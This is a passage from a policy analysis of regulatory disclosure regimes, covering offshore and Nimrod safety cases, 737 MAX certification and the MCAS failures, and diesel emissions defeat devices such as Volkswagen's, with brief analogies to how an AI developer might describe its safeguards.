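Steinzor, an American law professor, thinks the United States should not copy the British regime. Her main objection is secrecy. Only company managers, their consultants, the responsible officials and, in limited circumstances, a worker representative may read a complete safety case. Academics, insurers and campaigners cannot check it, whereas anyone can read an American factory's air or water pollution permit. She also argues that consultants fill the cases with risk calculations that mean little to people on a rig, and that the United States would never pay for enough inspectors.

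Hopkins agrees with Steinzor about the inspectors. He writes that safety case regimes have worked well only with a competent, independent and well-resourced regulator. Its staff need to be able to talk to company risk managers as equals, which he says requires much higher salaries. He concludes that the United States should build such a regulator. Steinzor doubts that it will, and would rather require the best available fail-safe technology, publish compliance documents and prosecute companies after accidents.

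BP is a difficult example for both Steinzor and Hopkins. Steinzor asks why a company with long North Sea experience did not bring its safety culture to the Gulf of Mexico. The contrast gives her reason to be sceptical of reports like those in the 1995 survey, in which 15 of 16 operating companies said the British rules were improving their operations abroad. On Hopkins's view the contrast is less surprising, because nobody in the Gulf made BP defend its plans before it drilled. But if good behaviour depends that heavily on the local regulator, it is harder to believe that writing safety cases changes a company's culture.

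Steinzor's complaint that Britain values lives too cheaply is less convincing. She compares Britain's £1 million, about $1.58 million at the time, with the $8.8 million used by the US Environmental Protection Agency. But she also mentions a multiplier of six, which would raise the British figure to about $9.5 million. Hopkins would also say that the regulator has largely stopped relying on the calculation.

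He has no comparable answer on secrecy. His five features give workers and the regulator a role in checking the case, but not the public. KP3 inspectors found that companies were not sharing good practice effectively, and being unable to read one another's cases probably doesn't help. Britain took a middle course more or less by accident. In March 2008, after a freedom-of-information request, HSE released information on the KP3 performance of individual operators and installations (HSE, *Offshore Industry*, 2008). This let outsiders learn something about how each company was doing without seeing its safety case.

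### The Nimrod safety case

The best-known failure of a safety case involved a military aircraft. Like the offshore industry, the Ministry of Defence used safety cases, but it had no outside regulator to accept or reject them.

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air. The crew could not reach the fire, and that part of the fuselage had no automatic fire suppression. The aircraft exploded, killing all 14 people on board. According to Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'*, fuel had probably overflowed from a tank and ignited on a hot pipe. Design decisions in 1969, 1979 and 1989 had all contributed to the danger.

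The ministry's project team and the manufacturer, BAE Systems, had drawn up a safety case for the Nimrod fleet, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser. The work ran from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who investigated the loss for the government, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). He judged that competent work on it would have found the fire risk and prevented the accident, according to a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*.

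Haddon-Cave (2017) reports in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that the engineers and aircrew at RAF Kinloss, where the Nimrods were based, had no part in writing the aircraft's safety case, and very few of them knew it existed. When officials signed it off during a PowerPoint presentation, 40 per cent of the risks were still open or not properly mitigated, including the one that destroyed XV230. The case did not address the lack of fire suppression in a bay where fuel ran close to pipes at 400 degrees.

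The people involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, according to the review as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. That record was some evidence of safety, but it included fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s, and it came partly from years when the aircraft were newer and the air force used them less heavily.

Haddon-Cave found that military safety cases in general had similar faults. They were long, obscure and disproportionately expensive, and they gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. Outside consultants wrote them, sometimes without ever visiting the type of aircraft, and the people who flew and maintained it had too little input. Cases for old aircraft were often little more than searches through decades-old design papers, which described the aircraft as designed and ignored its age.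 The consultants wrote to comply with a rule and set out to show that the aircraft was safe. Auditors then checked the process instead of the substance, and the finished document sat on a shelf.

Cullen, who later led the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, had heard similar complaints about railway safety cases. A former inspector of railways told him that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" and seldom asked whether the accepted case was adequate.

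Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases, which he still called invaluable. He recommended that the armed services and their regulator write them in-house, with a major role for front-line crews and maintainers. Each type of aircraft would have one concise case for its whole life and a single register of risks. The cases should be accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and light on documents. He also wanted to rename them "risk cases", because their purpose is to manage risk, not to assume safety.

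Hopkins draws a different lesson, that the Nimrod case failed because no independent regulator challenged it. The two remedies address different problems, and a good regime probably needs both. An outside expert may never hear about a leak that every mechanic at Kinloss knows of, while people who have flown an aircraft safely for 30 years are quite likely to believe it is safe despite the leak. ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator, now includes the Nimrod shortcomings in its guide for inspectors so that they know what to look for when they read a case.

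### Arguing that a system is safe

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, has a more basic objection that would apply even to a well-staffed regime. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she treats a safety case as an argument that a system is safe, and warns that this invites confirmation bias. Someone whose job is to show that an aircraft is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is, and to interpret doubtful evidence favourably. The regulator may pick up the same habit, since it starts from the company's argument. Haddon-Cave made a similar point when he called military safety cases self-fulfilling prophecies.

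Wilkinson accepts that the bias exists and says it is why Britain and Australia put so much weight on rigorous challenge by the regulator. He adds that prescriptive rules have the same weakness, because they imply that anyone who follows them will be safe. He found no source for Leveson's statement that offshore oil had much higher accident rates after adopting safety cases, and he rejects it.

Engineers argued about confirmation bias in safety cases on the System Safety Mailing List (2014). Peter Ladkin, a computer scientist, asked why, if the bias is such a big problem, the people who certify parts of civil aircraft do not suffer badly from it. Another participant, who had worked on a rail safety case for three years, agreed with Leveson about the bias but thought it affected every kind of regulation. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject some criticisms of safety cases, such as the idea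 that companies write them only at the end of development, but they consider the risk of confirmation bias credible.

The bias can do harm even if every regime has it, though that would be a reason not to single out safety cases. The safety case format may well make the bias worse, because a skilled writer can usually find some argument for the conclusion an employer wants, whereas a checklist item can simply fail. John McDermid and Tim Kelly, two specialists at the University of York, suggested to Haddon-Cave that a case should argue that "the risks are controlled" and point out where more work is necessary. Sujan (2016), after reviewing safety cases in six British industries, proposes that hospitals use them to set out risks and not to demonstrate that the risks are acceptable. Under either proposal the author is allowed to report bad news, but somebody still needs the job of looking for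 it.

### Signs of box-ticking

Nobody can directly observe whether a company thought hard about its hazards, but the cases above left traces that a regulator or a well-informed outsider could look for.

| Sign | Where it appeared | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| The people who run the system do not know the document | Nimrod crews and engineers; offshore workers in KP3 | Ask them which controls the document relies on |
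| The text would fit a different site equally well | Shared performance standards in KP3; the walruses in BP's spill plan | Compare documents and look for local detail |
| A standard has no measurable pass mark | KP3 performance standards | Ask which result would count as a failure |
| Risks are still open at sign-off | Nimrod, 40 per cent | Compare the risk register with the approval date |
| The document describes the system as designed | Military cases for old aircraft | Look for changes made since the last revision |
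| Audits examine only procedures | Ladbroke Grove; KP3 | Ask when an auditor last tested the equipment |
| Questions from reviewers lead only to more text | A possible reading of HSE's issue notes | Count the questions that led to a change in the system |

None of these signs is conclusive. A review might lead to few changes because the company's engineers had already fixed the problems, which is how HSE would explain its own figures. A shared standard is sensible for identical valves. Length, which critics often mention, is probably the least useful sign, since a complicated platform may need a long document. A case that spends as many pages on a handrail as on a gas leak is more suspicious.

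The signs also differ in how much access they require. If an AI developer described its methods, an outside reader could notice text that would fit any model, a test with no pass mark, or a change like the loosened threshold in the invented classifier example. But even a detailed and honest description would not show whether the safeguard was still working. HSE had accepted the safety cases for the platforms in KP3, and its inspectors found the faulty refuge ventilation by going offshore and testing it.

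## Aviation certification and records of how a system was built

A new airliner needs approval before it can carry passengers, much as a North Sea platform needs an accepted safety case before it can operate. Besides an argument that the design is safe, aviation regulators ask how the manufacturer developed and checked it, especially when it contains software. Much of what they receive is method disclosure, made to them and not to the public. Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX show how such disclosure can fail even when the regulator receives many documents.

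### How a design gets approved

The U.S. Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves an aircraft design by issuing a type certificate. Under the U.S. Code, it must first find that the aircraft is properly designed and manufactured, performs properly and meets minimum standards. The manufacturer and the FAA settle which rules apply and how the manufacturer will show compliance. The manufacturer then does the analyses and tests, submits the results and certifies that they demonstrate compliance. If the design does not meet a standard, the manufacturer must persuade the FAA that other features make it equally safe.

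When a manufacturer develops a new version of an old aircraft, it generally has to meet the latest rules only for the parts it changes and the parts those changes affect. When the FAA certified the 737 MAX in March 2017, it applied both recent rules and rules dating back to 1967, the year of the first 737.

FAA staff do only part of the checking. American law lets the agency delegate the rest, so employees of a large manufacturer may approve documents and determine whether designs comply with regulations on the FAA's behalf. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a team from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, describes in detail how this worked at Boeing in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). Boeing's delegated organisation had about 1,500 people. The FAA office overseeing it had 45, including 24 engineers, and was responsible for five families of Boeing airliner.

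Most aviation authorities delegate, partly because it gives them access to experts they do not employ. The review team thought that even extensive delegation does not have to compromise safety if the authority stays closely involved. But the company still pays the employees who check their colleagues' work for the government, and the team reported signs of "undue pressure" on Boeing staff who did this work.

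### Judging software by how people made it

For software, manufacturers usually show compliance by following DO-178C, a standard published in 2011 by the industry body RTCA. Its criteria largely concern how engineers specified, wrote and checked a program, and it does not set a maximum failure rate.

The amount of checking depends on how much harm the software could do, which a separate safety assessment rates at one of five levels.

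| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | What the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, such as loss of the aircraft | 71 | Each condition's separate effect on a decision |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | Both outcomes of every decision |
| C | Major | 62 | Every statement in the code |
| D | Minor | 26 | No set share of the code |
| E | None | 0 | No set share of the code |

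An objective is something the manufacturer must show, for instance that the requirements are consistent or that the code complies with them. The manufacturer describes in a plan how it will show this.

Suppose a program has to push an aircraft's nose down when the flaps are up, the autopilot is off and the nose is too high relative to the airflow. Under DO-178C, engineers link this requirement to the more detailed requirements below it, then to the code and the tests. This is called traceability. A reviewer can start with the requirement and see whether anyone tested it, or start with a line of code and find out why it is there.

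The engineers write their tests from the requirements and then measure how much of the code those tests ran, which is called structural coverage. In the example, a single test with all three conditions true would run the instruction to push the nose down, which is enough for level C. Level B needs a second test in which the program decides not to push. Level A needs evidence that each condition can change the decision by itself, which takes four tests: one with all three conditions true, and three with a different condition false each time. Testing every combination would take eight. With ten conditions joined in the same way, level A needs 11 tests, while testing every combination would take 1,024.

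If the tests never run some of the code, there may be a missing test, a missing requirement or code that nobody needs. Someone other than the author must also check the work for 30 of the 71 objectives at level A, but that person can work for the same company.

All this mainly compares the program with its requirements. If a broken sensor wrongly reports that the nose is too high, the program in the example will push the nose down as specified and still pass all four tests. The safety assessment of the whole system is meant to address whether the program should have relied on one sensor.

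### Diligence or safety?

Critics of DO-178C complain that none of its objectives directly measures how safe a program is. The objectives record that somebody reviewed, traced or tested something. According to Lynx, which sells aircraft software, detractors call this "safety by checklist" and think the standard prescribes unnecessary work while sometimes neglecting important areas. Lynx itself says the standard gives little guidance on how to write good requirements. There is also little hard evidence that the prescribed activities make software safer.

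Defenders reply that no practical test can confirm a rate as low as one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, because of the 3/n limit. A regulator that ignored how engineers built the software would have little other evidence to judge it by.

They can also point to aviation's safety record. In the years before the Joint Authorities Technical Review, airliners worldwide averaged one fatal crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights, and American airlines had lost one passenger in more than ten years. In *Understanding the Overarching Properties*, a NASA guide to a possible alternative, Holloway (2019) admits that nobody has demonstrated in the abstract that the current approach is sufficient, but he thinks its practical record is impressive.

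That record also reflects pilots, maintenance, backup systems and decades of accident investigation, and nobody can say how much of it is due to DO-178C. Still, with that record, it is hard to believe that the standard routinely lets dangerous software through. Meeting 71 objectives does not prove a failure rate, as critics rightly say, but tracing a requirement to its tests can find a mistake whether or not anyone can measure the benefit.

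### Three properties instead of a checklist

In December 2015 the FAA invited engineers to a workshop on reducing its long lists of objectives to something more general. It was moving the same way elsewhere, and soon rewrote its rules for small aircraft to specify results more often than designs. The workshop led to three "Overarching Properties", which Holloway explains in detail:

- **Intent:** the written description of what the system should do correctly and completely captures what people need from it, including safety.
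- **Correctness:** the system does what the description says under foreseeable conditions.
- **Innocuity:** any part of the system that the description does not require has no unacceptable effect on safety.

Holloway imagines an oracle, Quinn, who always answers truthfully whether a product has these properties. An official with access to Quinn could approve software without knowing anything about how engineers built it or whether they were competent. No such oracle exists, so Holloway concludes that officials will still need insight into the development process. A company using the properties must define its process and follow it, keep its evidence under change control, and make sure the safety assessment covers the whole product.

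The properties are meant to give companies another route to approval, and those that prefer DO-178C can keep using it. A company could even propose using DO-178C to show that a product has the three properties.

Judging whether a product has them proved difficult. The working group spent much of 2017 and 2018 developing criteria for this, until case studies exposed problems with the approach. It then turned to written arguments backed by evidence and published guidance on them in 2022, as Daw and Holloway recount in *From Skepticism to Understanding*. The result looks a lot like a safety case. The attempt to get away from lists of activities led to argument disclosure, which still rests on a good deal of method disclosure.

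Supporters have challenged doubters to describe a product that has all three properties but should still be rejected, and by 2019 nobody had done so. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because Intent is so broad that almost any dangerous flaw could count as a failure to write down what people needed. The properties may be sufficient almost by definition, and the hard part would then be showing that a product has them.

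The properties have still been useful for finding gaps in evidence. Daw and Holloway list a case study of a neural network that monitors battery health in an aircraft's backup power supply. Its assessors could show Innocuity but not fully show Intent or Correctness, because of doubts about whether the data were representative. Someone who saw only the network's test scores could easily have missed these gaps.

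### How MCAS outgrew its safety analysis

On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the sea off Indonesia. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa. The two crashes killed all 346 people on board. In both cases faulty sensor readings indicated that the nose was too high, and a function called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down in response.

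The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) is software in the MAX's flight control computer that moves the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Boeing needed it because the MAX might otherwise have failed the FAA's handling rules in certain high-speed turns. Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds after flight tests showed that the aircraft also behaved unacceptably as it approached a stall, the point at which the wings lose lift.

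According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, Boeing analysed possible failures using Revision C of the MCAS software requirements, which contained only high-speed values. Revision D added the low-speed values, and the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E. The review team found no documented safety analysis of the MCAS software after Revision C. The developer in the invented classifier example made a similar mistake when it loosened the blocking threshold and kept citing a test done before the change.

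Boeing concluded that extending MCAS to low speeds did not require a new assessment, because it considered high speed the critical case. It also reasoned that several false activations would be no worse than one, because the pilots would correct the aircraft's trim after each. On the Lion Air flight, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times.

The assumption about pilots came partly from FAA guidance for test flights, which often allows one second to recognise a fault and three to react. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees per second, so it would move 1.08 degrees in four seconds, which Boeing expected a pilot to manage easily. A pilot who took eight seconds would face twice that movement. The review team could find no studies supporting the guidance. Test pilots know which fault is coming, and a NASA study of airline pilots had found response times much longer than the guidance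 allows.

Boeing's analysis of faulty sensors had a different gap. The aircraft had two sensors measuring the angle of the nose to the airflow, and Boeing analysed what it considered the worst case, in which one stopped working and the other gave a false reading. Because this case was already catastrophic, Boeing did not update the analysis when it added MCAS. But MCAS used only one sensor at a time, so a single false reading could trigger it.

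Even a figure that met its target could be misleading. For one type of MCAS failure classed as hazardous, the target was a probability of one in ten million. Boeing multiplied the failure's probability by one in 1,000, the assumed chance that the aircraft would be in a certain part of its flight range. A system with a failure probability of one in 10,000 would therefore have met the target. The review team thought that the one-in-1,000 figure was meant for choosing flight tests and that using it here was not standard industry practice. A regulator that saw only the final probability could not have raised this objection.

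### What Boeing told the FAA

The best evidence on Boeing's intentions comes from *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. It quotes an internal email from June 2013, in which a Boeing employee warned that emphasising that MCAS was new might bring "greater certification and training impact". Boeing employees decided to describe it to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim, an existing system, while still calling it MCAS among themselves. They checked this with a colleague authorised to act for the FAA, who agreed.

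Boeing told the committee that it had repeatedly disclosed MCAS to the FAA by name and had called it "new". The committee accepts that Boeing did not hide MCAS from regulators but objects to how Boeing described it, citing a government inspector general's finding that Boeing's early briefings contained limited information. The briefings presented MCAS as a change to Speed Trim that would activate only in limited conditions, so FAA engineers did not examine it closely.

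The written record did little to correct this impression. Boeing had produced many of the MAX documents by revising those for the previous 737, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the description of MCAS was split across several of them. The certification plans never described its extension to low speeds. Boeing submitted only a summary of its hazard analysis, too late for the FAA to influence the design. Important assumptions appeared only in internal Boeing documents. The FAA knew that MCAS existed, but its staff could not have learned from Boeing's submissions which signals the system used or how far it could move the stabiliser.

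Delegation made things worse. The FAA at first kept responsibility for safety documents related to MCAS but later handed it to Boeing's delegates. The delegates could not easily pass on their doubts, because company procedure was to try to resolve problems internally before going to FAA engineers.

Pilots knew even less than the FAA. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, Boeing asked in March 2016 to leave MCAS out of the crew's operating manual, saying that it operated only far outside normal flight conditions. Without that information, the FAA board that decides how much training pilots need could not properly assess the system.

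The day before the Lion Air crash, the aircraft had the same problem on another flight. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit recognised what was happening and told the crew how to cut the power to the stabiliser. The captain later logged several warnings but not the use of the cut-off switches, so the next crew never learned what had worked.

Better disclosure might have prevented the crashes. The Joint Authorities Technical Review thought that FAA staff who fully understood MCAS would probably have demanded a special analysis, which would probably have revealed how the stabiliser could overpower the pilots' controls. The review had the benefit of hindsight, but its judgement is plausible because Boeing already knew what the FAA needed to find out. The FAA only had to learn that Boeing had changed the function and ask what happened when the sensor was wrong.

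Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification of the 737 MAX had followed the rules. The House committee took this as clear evidence that the regulatory system was broken, since a compliant aircraft had crashed twice in less than five months. But the MAX may not have fully complied, as the review team had asked the FAA to re-examine whether it met three of the agency's rules. The team's chair, Christopher Hart, also warned that a complex aircraft can comply with every applicable rule and still be unsafe.

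### The disclosure duty of 2020

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which added a duty to disclose "safety critical information" to the U.S. Code. It applies to manufacturers of large aircraft, and they must send the information to the FAA even if it has delegated the checking. They have to disclose:

- how any system works and can fail, if it can change the aircraft's path or speed without a command from the crew
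- the same information about the autopilot and automatic throttle
- any failure or operating condition that they expect to have a hazardous or catastrophic result
- any handling problem that would break the rules without software to correct it
- a safety assessment of these systems and of any other system or part whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic.

The fourth item comes close to describing MCAS. Under the U.S. Code, manufacturers must also report new information, and any change to the design or analysis that would materially alter what they have already submitted. The FAA must set several points during certification to check whether a system has changed enough to count as novel. It must also ensure that the manuals describe these automatic systems and explain how to respond when they go wrong.

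A manufacturer that knowingly breaks the duty can be fined up to $1 million per violation. This is small compared with the price of an airliner, so the FAA's power to refuse a certificate is probably the stronger deterrent. The FAA must also revoke the airline pilot's certificate of anyone who knowingly makes a false statement about these matters while acting for the manufacturer.

Requiring companies to report changes to the design as well as the analysis is an improvement. Boeing had decided that extending MCAS to low speeds did not require a new safety assessment. Under the new law, it would probably still have had to report the extension, because the extension changed what the system did. The words "materially" and "knowingly" are more open to argument. A company whose engineers sincerely think a change is unimportant may not report it, and the FAA would find it hard to prove that they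 knew it was important.

One way to judge whether the duty works is to compare a manufacturer's internal list of changes with what the FAA received, and to see how long each item took to arrive. This would be more informative than accident figures, which will not quickly show an effect because manufacturers certify few new airliners and fatal crashes are rare.

### What a useful method record contains

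The MCAS case suggests four things that a description of methods should cover.

| Part of the record | What a reader should be able to learn | What went wrong with MCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Design | What the system does, which information it relies on and how much it can do | No single document gave the full description |
| Assumptions | What must be true for the safety analysis to hold, and the evidence for it | The four-second response had no known study behind it |
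| Changes | Which version each test or analysis covers | The analysis stopped at Revision C, but the FAA certified Revision E |
| Checks | Who reviewed the work, who employs them and what they saw | Boeing's delegates took over safety documents that the FAA had meant to review |

Changes are probably the easiest of these to record. They only require a version number beside every result, and a reader who knows nothing about aerodynamics can notice that version C is not version E. Assumptions take more work because somebody has to find evidence for them. The Joint Authorities Technical Review also wanted manufacturers to test what happens when an assumption fails, for example when pilots do not correct the trim.

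Records are more useful when they link assumptions to the requirements that depend on them. Boeing kept some assumptions in separate internal documents, so engineers who changed a requirement had no obvious prompt to check whether the assumptions behind it still held. DO-178C's links from requirements to code and tests would not necessarily have helped, because they start from requirements already accepted.

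After the crashes, the FAA had an independent team of safety, systems and flight-test experts evaluate the redesigned MCAS, according to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022). A regulator could not give every part of an aircraft that much expert attention. The Joint Authorities Technical Review also proposed that the FAA refuse to accept a function's description if it is scattered across several documents. This would take the regulator less work because the manufacturer would have to assemble the full account, which it can do far more easily than an office with 24 engineers.

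## Emissions tests and the duty to declare how engines are controlled

Aviation regulators rely on records of how engineers built an aircraft partly because nobody can measure a failure rate as low as one in a billion hours. Engine exhaust is much easier to measure, which favors a performance-based rule, but American regulators have twice discovered that diesel engines were emitting far more on the road than in the laboratory. The regulators had also required manufacturers to describe the software that controls emissions, so the diesel cases show what disclosing methods can add to a limit on measured emissions.

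### A limit, a test and a certificate

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets a maximum for each pollutant. By 1998 the limit for truck engines was 4.0 grams of nitrogen oxides (NOx) per horsepower-hour of work. NOx contributes to smog. To stay below a limit, a car maker might adjust the fuel mixture, make the car lighter or fit pollution controls, according to The Regulatory Review's *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*.

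EPA's Federal Test Procedure sets the conditions for measuring emissions. A car is tested on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn while the car stays still. The driver follows a published pattern of speeds, called a drive cycle. If the vehicle passes, the manufacturer can apply for a certificate of conformity, which it needs to sell the model. Manufacturers must later submit results for vehicles already in use.

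A fixed test cycle is repeatable, is the same for every company, and lets engineers find out whether a design complies before they build a factory for it. The drawback is that engineers also know exactly which conditions the test covers.

### Truck engines in the 1990s

In a diesel engine, changing when fuel enters the cylinder can save fuel but produce more NOx. EPA alleged that from 1987 to 1998 the leading truck engine manufacturers programmed their engines to make this change on the highway but not during the emissions test, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia in *United States of America v. Caterpillar, Inc.* (2002). On the highway, NOx rose to two or three times the 4.0-gram limit.

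An EPA official explained in Transport Topics' *Diesel Engine Makers Say EPA Knew About Designs and Test* that the engine's computer sensed time, speed and temperature, and kept NOx low only while these resembled test conditions. If a test lasted five minutes, for example, the engine would run cleanly for five minutes.

Suppose an engine emits exactly 4 grams in conditions like those of the test and 10 grams on the highway. A truck that does four-fifths of its work on the highway would average 8.8 grams, more than twice the limit, even though its engine passes the test.

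The seven manufacturers sold 1.3 million of these engines, according to EPA. In *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Nash put the excess NOx emissions at more than a million tons. They cite an estimate that this was like adding 65 million cars a year to the roads, and write that the excess pollution may have contributed to more than 4,100 early deaths.

The companies replied that the rules did not clearly prohibit what they had done, and that EPA had known about their designs for years. Transport Topics' *Evidence Grows That EPA Knew About Diesel Engine Test Flaws* reports that European vehicle manufacturers said they had warned as early as 1991 that engine makers would tune their electronics to meet the urban requirement while emitting more on the highway. EPA could have foreseen this tuning by comparing the test with how trucks are normally driven, without suspecting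 anyone of fraud.

The manufacturers settled in 1998 without admitting liability and agreed to pay $83 million, or about $64 per engine. This was small beside the value of the fuel saved. EPA later estimated that cutting an engine's NOx emissions from 6 grams to 2.5 would raise its fuel consumption by 2.5 per cent, at an average cost of $3,620 over the engine's life. The settlements also made the companies meet the next NOx standard, 2.5 grams, 15 months early, which was much more expensive than the fine. But they let the companies keep selling the old engines until October 2002, because the whole industry depended on those engines by the time EPA acted, and refusing to certify them would have shut the assembly lines immediately.

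### How Volkswagen's cars recognised the test

Volkswagen's case is less open to dispute because the company pleaded guilty. In its January 2017 plea agreement with the Justice Department, it admitted that supervisors had realised around 2006 that they could not design a diesel that both met the new American NOx limit and attracted enough buyers. Engineers instead wrote software that detected the published drive cycles.

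The first version apparently made mistakes. In 2012 parts began to fail in customers' cars, and engineers suspected that some cars were staying in test mode on the road, which strained the exhaust system. They redesigned the software to work as follows:

1. The car starts in "street mode", with weaker emission controls.
2. The software checks whether the driving matches a standard test, and whether anyone is turning the steering wheel. On a dynamometer, nobody does.
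3. If the car appears to be on test, it switches to "dyno mode" and meets the NOx limit.
4. Otherwise it stays in street mode.

In street mode, NOx emissions were sometimes 35 times the American standard. Larger cars from Audi, a Volkswagen subsidiary, used a different method. Outside tests, they injected less AdBlue, a urea solution that removes NOx from the exhaust. Using less AdBlue allowed a smaller tank, a bigger boot and more miles between services.

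When some engineers objected in 2006, a supervisor told them to continue and, in effect, not to get caught. In 2012, when engineers explained the likely cause of the broken parts, two supervisors told them to destroy the document they had used to illustrate it. Volkswagen later installed the steering-wheel check in cars it had already sold, telling customers and regulators that the software update was an improvement.

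### Discovery and wider tests

On-road tests exposed Volkswagen after the certification test and the regulators' routine checks had failed to. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, paid West Virginia University to measure emissions from three diesel cars on the road, two of them Volkswagens. The Volkswagens emitted up to about 40 times the NOx allowed in the certification test, so the researchers could see that something was wrong without knowing anything about the software.

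Volkswagen employees learned of the road results in March 2014. The California Air Resources Board (CARB) then ran its own tests and asked the company increasingly detailed questions. Supervisors decided to appear cooperative while hiding the software, and offered technical fixes that did not address the cause. EPA formally accused the company on 18 September 2015, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, about 18 months after employees had learned of the results.

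EPA then told manufacturers that it would add tests to detect cheating software, as Fleet Maintenance's *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen* reports. California began varying its laboratory procedures and measuring cars on the road. EPA had already widened the tests for trucks after the earlier scandal. Volvo's settlement, published by EPA (2013), added a European test protocol with two further sets of limits.

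A varied test is harder for software to recognise, but its results are harder to interpret. Emissions on a road depend on traffic, hills and weather, so two accurate measurements of the same car can differ. The regulator has to decide how much difference to allow, and a manufacturer can be less sure in advance that its car will pass. A fixed test cycle was meant to avoid these problems.

### Why effort goes to whatever the test measures

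Even an honest company can neglect what nobody measures. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, give the example of paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Teachers may work harder, but critics expect them to spend less time on curiosity, creative thinking and writing, which the test does not cover.

A simplified version of their model applies to engines. Suppose a manufacturer puts effort t₁ into cutting emissions in the test and t₂ into cutting them everywhere else. Both need the same engineers, so the cost C depends on total effort. The regulator sees only the test, and in effect pays the company an amount a for each unit of t₁. The company therefore maximises:

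a × t₁ − C(t₁ + t₂)

An extra unit of either kind of effort costs the same, but only t₁ earns anything, so the company sets t₂ to zero. If total effort T costs T²/2, each extra unit costs about T, and the company adds effort until T equals the reward, a. With a reward of 10, the company puts in 10 units of effort on the test and none on the road. Doubling the reward raises test effort to 20 units but leaves road effort at zero, so a stricter penalty for failing the test would not have helped.

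The full model also includes errors in measurement and the worker's dislike of risk. It allows for effort that improves the measured result and nothing else, such as manipulating a company's accounts. Volkswagen's software is another example, and it was probably much cheaper than redesigning the engine.

Holmstrom and Milgrom show that an employer may do best to pay a fixed wage and ignore measured performance. This can work for teachers, who would do some good teaching anyway, but it is unlikely to work for engine makers, because cutting NOx worsens fuel economy and loses them customers. A regulator can instead measure more of what it cares about, as it does with road tests, or restrict activities that compete with those goals. Employers impose such restrictions when they forbid private business during working hours, and Holmstrom and Milgrom expect them to be strictest where performance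 is hard to measure. The American ban on software that defeats emission controls is a similar restriction.

### Coglianese's other pitfalls

*The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, 2017) describes several problems with performance standards, including gaming. Coglianese summarises four in *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards*, published in The Regulatory Review. He groups gaming with outright fraud and treats "teaching to the test" separately, as satisfying the letter of the law in a way that serves the company better than the public. The truck engine makers would say they did only the latter. In practice the categories overlap, and a regulator may need a court to decide which one applies.

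The problem he calls "tunnel vision" starts with the regulator, which sets a target for one goal and forgets another, so it can cause harm even when nobody cheats. American rules once required medicine containers that children could not open. Many adults also had trouble opening them, so they left them open, which increased the risk of poisoning. The first airbag tests used dummies the size of an average man. Airbags that passed these tests killed children and smaller adults in otherwise minor crashes, until regulators added dummies of other sizes.

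The remaining pitfall is conflict, because companies and campaigners still fight over how strict the number should be, even under flexible rules. In July 2026 EPA proposed changes to its newest NOx standards for trucks. Eight environmental groups objected that the changes would deeply undermine the expected reductions, as set out in NRDC's *Coalition Comments on EPA's Proposed Repeal of Heavy-Duty Truck Pollution Standards* (2026).

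Coglianese accepts that any type of regulation can run into these problems and that performance standards may still be the best choice in some settings, but he objects that their reputation rests mostly on theory. In *The Law of the Test* (2017), he and Nash conclude from the diesel cases that regulators who use such standards must keep watching for tactics that pass the test but defeat its purpose.

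### What manufacturers have to declare

Since long before the Volkswagen scandal, American regulators have also required applications for a certificate to describe every "auxiliary emission control device", or AECD. Despite the name, an AECD is often software. The term covers any part of the design that senses conditions such as speed, temperature or gear in order to change how the emission controls work.

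An auxiliary emission control device (AECD) can be legal, such as one that reduces emission controls for a few minutes to keep the engine from overheating. An AECD is an illegal "defeat device" if it makes the controls less effective in conditions that drivers can reasonably expect to meet. Exceptions apply if the official test substantially covers those conditions, if the device is needed to prevent damage or an accident, or if it does no more than is needed to start the engine.

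EPA's *Information requirements* (2011) set out the duty for cars:

| When | What the manufacturer must provide |
|---|---|
| With the application | A list of all AECDs, what each one senses and controls, a justification for each, and the reason it is not a defeat device |
| When it changes a model in production | What changed and why, which vehicles it affects, and the effect on emissions |
| Within 15 working days of a request from EPA | Detailed technical descriptions, calibration settings, and any information needed to show that there are no defeat devices |

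The company must both describe the device and defend it, which combines method disclosure with argument disclosure. The parallel rules for trucks let EPA reject a justification in light of currently available technology, according to EPA (2011). A justification that was acceptable when every engine overheated may therefore be rejected once a competitor has solved the problem.

The main weakness of a fixed test is that it shows EPA how the engine behaves in only one set of conditions. The declaration addresses this with a list of AECDs, which should show what changes outside those conditions. In the truck case, the court said the purpose was to make sure that emissions in normal use are consistent with the test results.

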